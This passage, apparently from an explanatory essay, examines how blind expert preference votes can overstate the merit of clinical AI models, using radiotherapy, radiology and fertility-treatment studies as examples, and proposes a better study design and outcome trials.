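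This may be why the program in Toronto did less well when physicians were choosing plans for actual treatment. Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the main cause was a change in how the treating physicians perceived and preferred the program's plans. The oncologists didn't know which plans came from the program, so they could not simply have distrusted a machine, but they may have recognised an unfamiliar style. In the brain tumour study, oncologists who tried to guess which plan was the machine's were right about half the time, compared with about a third by chance, which the researchers called a weak trend.

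With about 50 different patients in each group, the observed drop of 22 percentage points is compatible with a true drop of anywhere from about 5 to 39, and the 61% is compatible with no preference at all. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because a doctor who will have to treat the patient may look more carefully or may just be more cautious about anything unusual. Still, when raters judge old cases with nothing at stake, their preference may overstate how often doctors would choose the model's answer in practice.

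### Several answers against one

A comparison can also favour the model by including more AI answers than human ones. In the radiology study, oncologists chose among three impressions, two of them written by AI, and picked an AI-written one about 70% of the time. Random choices would have produced 67%, so this result doesn't show a clear preference for AI.

The brain tumour study had the opposite imbalance. For 55 of its 61 patients, the oncologist chose between two manual plans and one machine plan, and for the other six, between one of each. The oncologists chose a manual plan 63.9% of the time and the machine plan 36.1% of the time. Tsang and colleagues allowed for the unequal numbers by comparing the machine's share of the choices with its share of the plans, which was 34.5%, and found the two practically equal.

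### What the fertility votes leave open

Two of the three answers in the Chengdu study came from models, so random voting would have given the original decision 33.3% of the votes. It received 22.7%. Having two model answers against one original explains part of the models' combined 77%, but not why the imitation model alone received more than twice as many votes as the original.

Most of the other explanations remain possible. The specialists worked at the centre whose decisions the models had learned to imitate. They judged past cases, so their votes could not affect a patient, and they saw only the written case. The models also tended to recommend the centre's most common regimen, and raters from the same centre are more likely to prefer a popular choice even if it is no better.

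The explanations may have influenced the votes as much as the treatments did. The imitation model matched the original treatment type for 73.8% of test patients and the original regimen for 63.7%, so it matched both for at least 37%. If the 100 cases in the vote were similar, the specialists were choosing between answers with the same treatment type and regimen in more than a third of them, and only the dose, the diagnosis or the writing could have decided those votes.

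The imitation model may also have recommended better care for some patients. That would account for the votes, but so would a model that had learned the centre's usual choices and explained them well.

### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would collect three decisions for each patient: the treating doctor's, the model's, and that of a second clinician working alone from the same file as the model. Raters would compare two decisions at a time, so that neither has an extra chance to win. If they also prefer the second clinician's decision to the original, the model's win may have little to do with AI. The file may have left out the treating doctor's reasons, or decisions may look better when the person making them has no other patients waiting.

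Comparison with the second clinician would not show whether the model wins because its choices are popular. In the 60 to 40 example, the second clinician is as likely as the first to favour B, so each wins half of the decided comparisons between them, while the model wins 60% of its own. To measure the effect of popularity, the researchers would ask a larger group of clinicians what they would choose and enter the most common answer as another competitor. If the model beats the original decision no more often than the most common answer does, the raters' votes give no reason to think the model has learned more than what most clinicians do.

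The raters would first see only the decisions, in an identical format such as "antagonist regimen, 150 IU". They would vote, read the reasoning and vote again. Any change between the two votes would measure the effect of the reasoning. The researchers could also ask the treating doctor, soon after the visit, what mattered that is not in the file, and give the answer to half of the raters. If those raters favour the original decision more often than the others do, the file was missing something relevant.

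Half of the raters should come from other centres, and none should have helped to build the model. The panel should have more than two or three raters, because individual tastes vary so much. In the radiology study, agreement on the preferred version was 0.29 among oncologists and 0.03 among the independent radiologists, where 0 means chance agreement. When the lung cancer graders assessed the board's decisions, their weighted kappa was 0.17, and one was consistently stricter than the other.

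Researchers should report how well raters agreed before they discussed their scores. The urgent-care reviewers had a respectable average kappa of 0.756, but that measures agreement between their final scores. In 114 of the 199 visits where the AI and the physician differed, the first two reviewers disagreed so much that a third joined them and all three discussed the case. Shahriar asks why such simple complaints caused such large disagreements and whether the discussions tended to favor the AI or the physicians, but the published results don't answer either question.

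The study should make some of the comparisons before treatment and show the treating team the result, to test the effect of stakes. It should also include the cases where the model is unsure, or at least report how doctors' decisions fared in them.

Even a perfect vote would measure only raters' opinions, so the last step is to compare outcomes. When the model and the doctor recommend different treatments, and experts consider both acceptable, researchers could randomly assign patients who consent to one or the other. Detecting a small difference would take a large, expensive trial. For example, detecting a three-percentage-point rise in the live birth rate would require 3,800 women per group. If the model and the doctors disagree on 40% of patients, researchers would have to screen about 19,000 women to find that many, even if everyone eligible agreed to take part. A smaller trial could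 still detect large effects, or differences in more common outcomes such as side effects.

### Acceptable to peers

A blind preference does show that other experts find the model's answers acceptable, and often attractive. Asking experts whether they would accept an answer measures this better than asking which one they prefer. In Toronto, the share of the model's prostate plans that oncologists found acceptable fell only from 92% to 86% when their choices determined patients' treatment, while the share they chose fell from 83% to 61%. In the brain tumour study, experts accepted more than 90% of both the machine's plans and the manual ones.

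Acceptance is weak evidence where the experts may share a false belief, because they will also accept model answers based on that belief. It is much more useful when researchers can check the most important features of a decision in other ways. A radiotherapy plan, for example, comes with a calculated dose to the tumour and to each nearby organ. Researchers can check those doses directly and use the oncologist's approval to assess the remaining trade-offs between them.

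In that situation, a model can be worth using even if experts only consider its answers as good as the usual ones, because it is faster or cheaper. The machine saved an average of 46 minutes per brain tumour plan, and UHN reports that planning for prostate cancer fell from 118 hours to 47. Doctors also have to be willing to use the model. The prostate software took about six months to build, but getting everyone at the centre comfortable with it took more than two years. UroToday's *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative intent radiation treatment* (2022) reports that the software had become part of standard care there.
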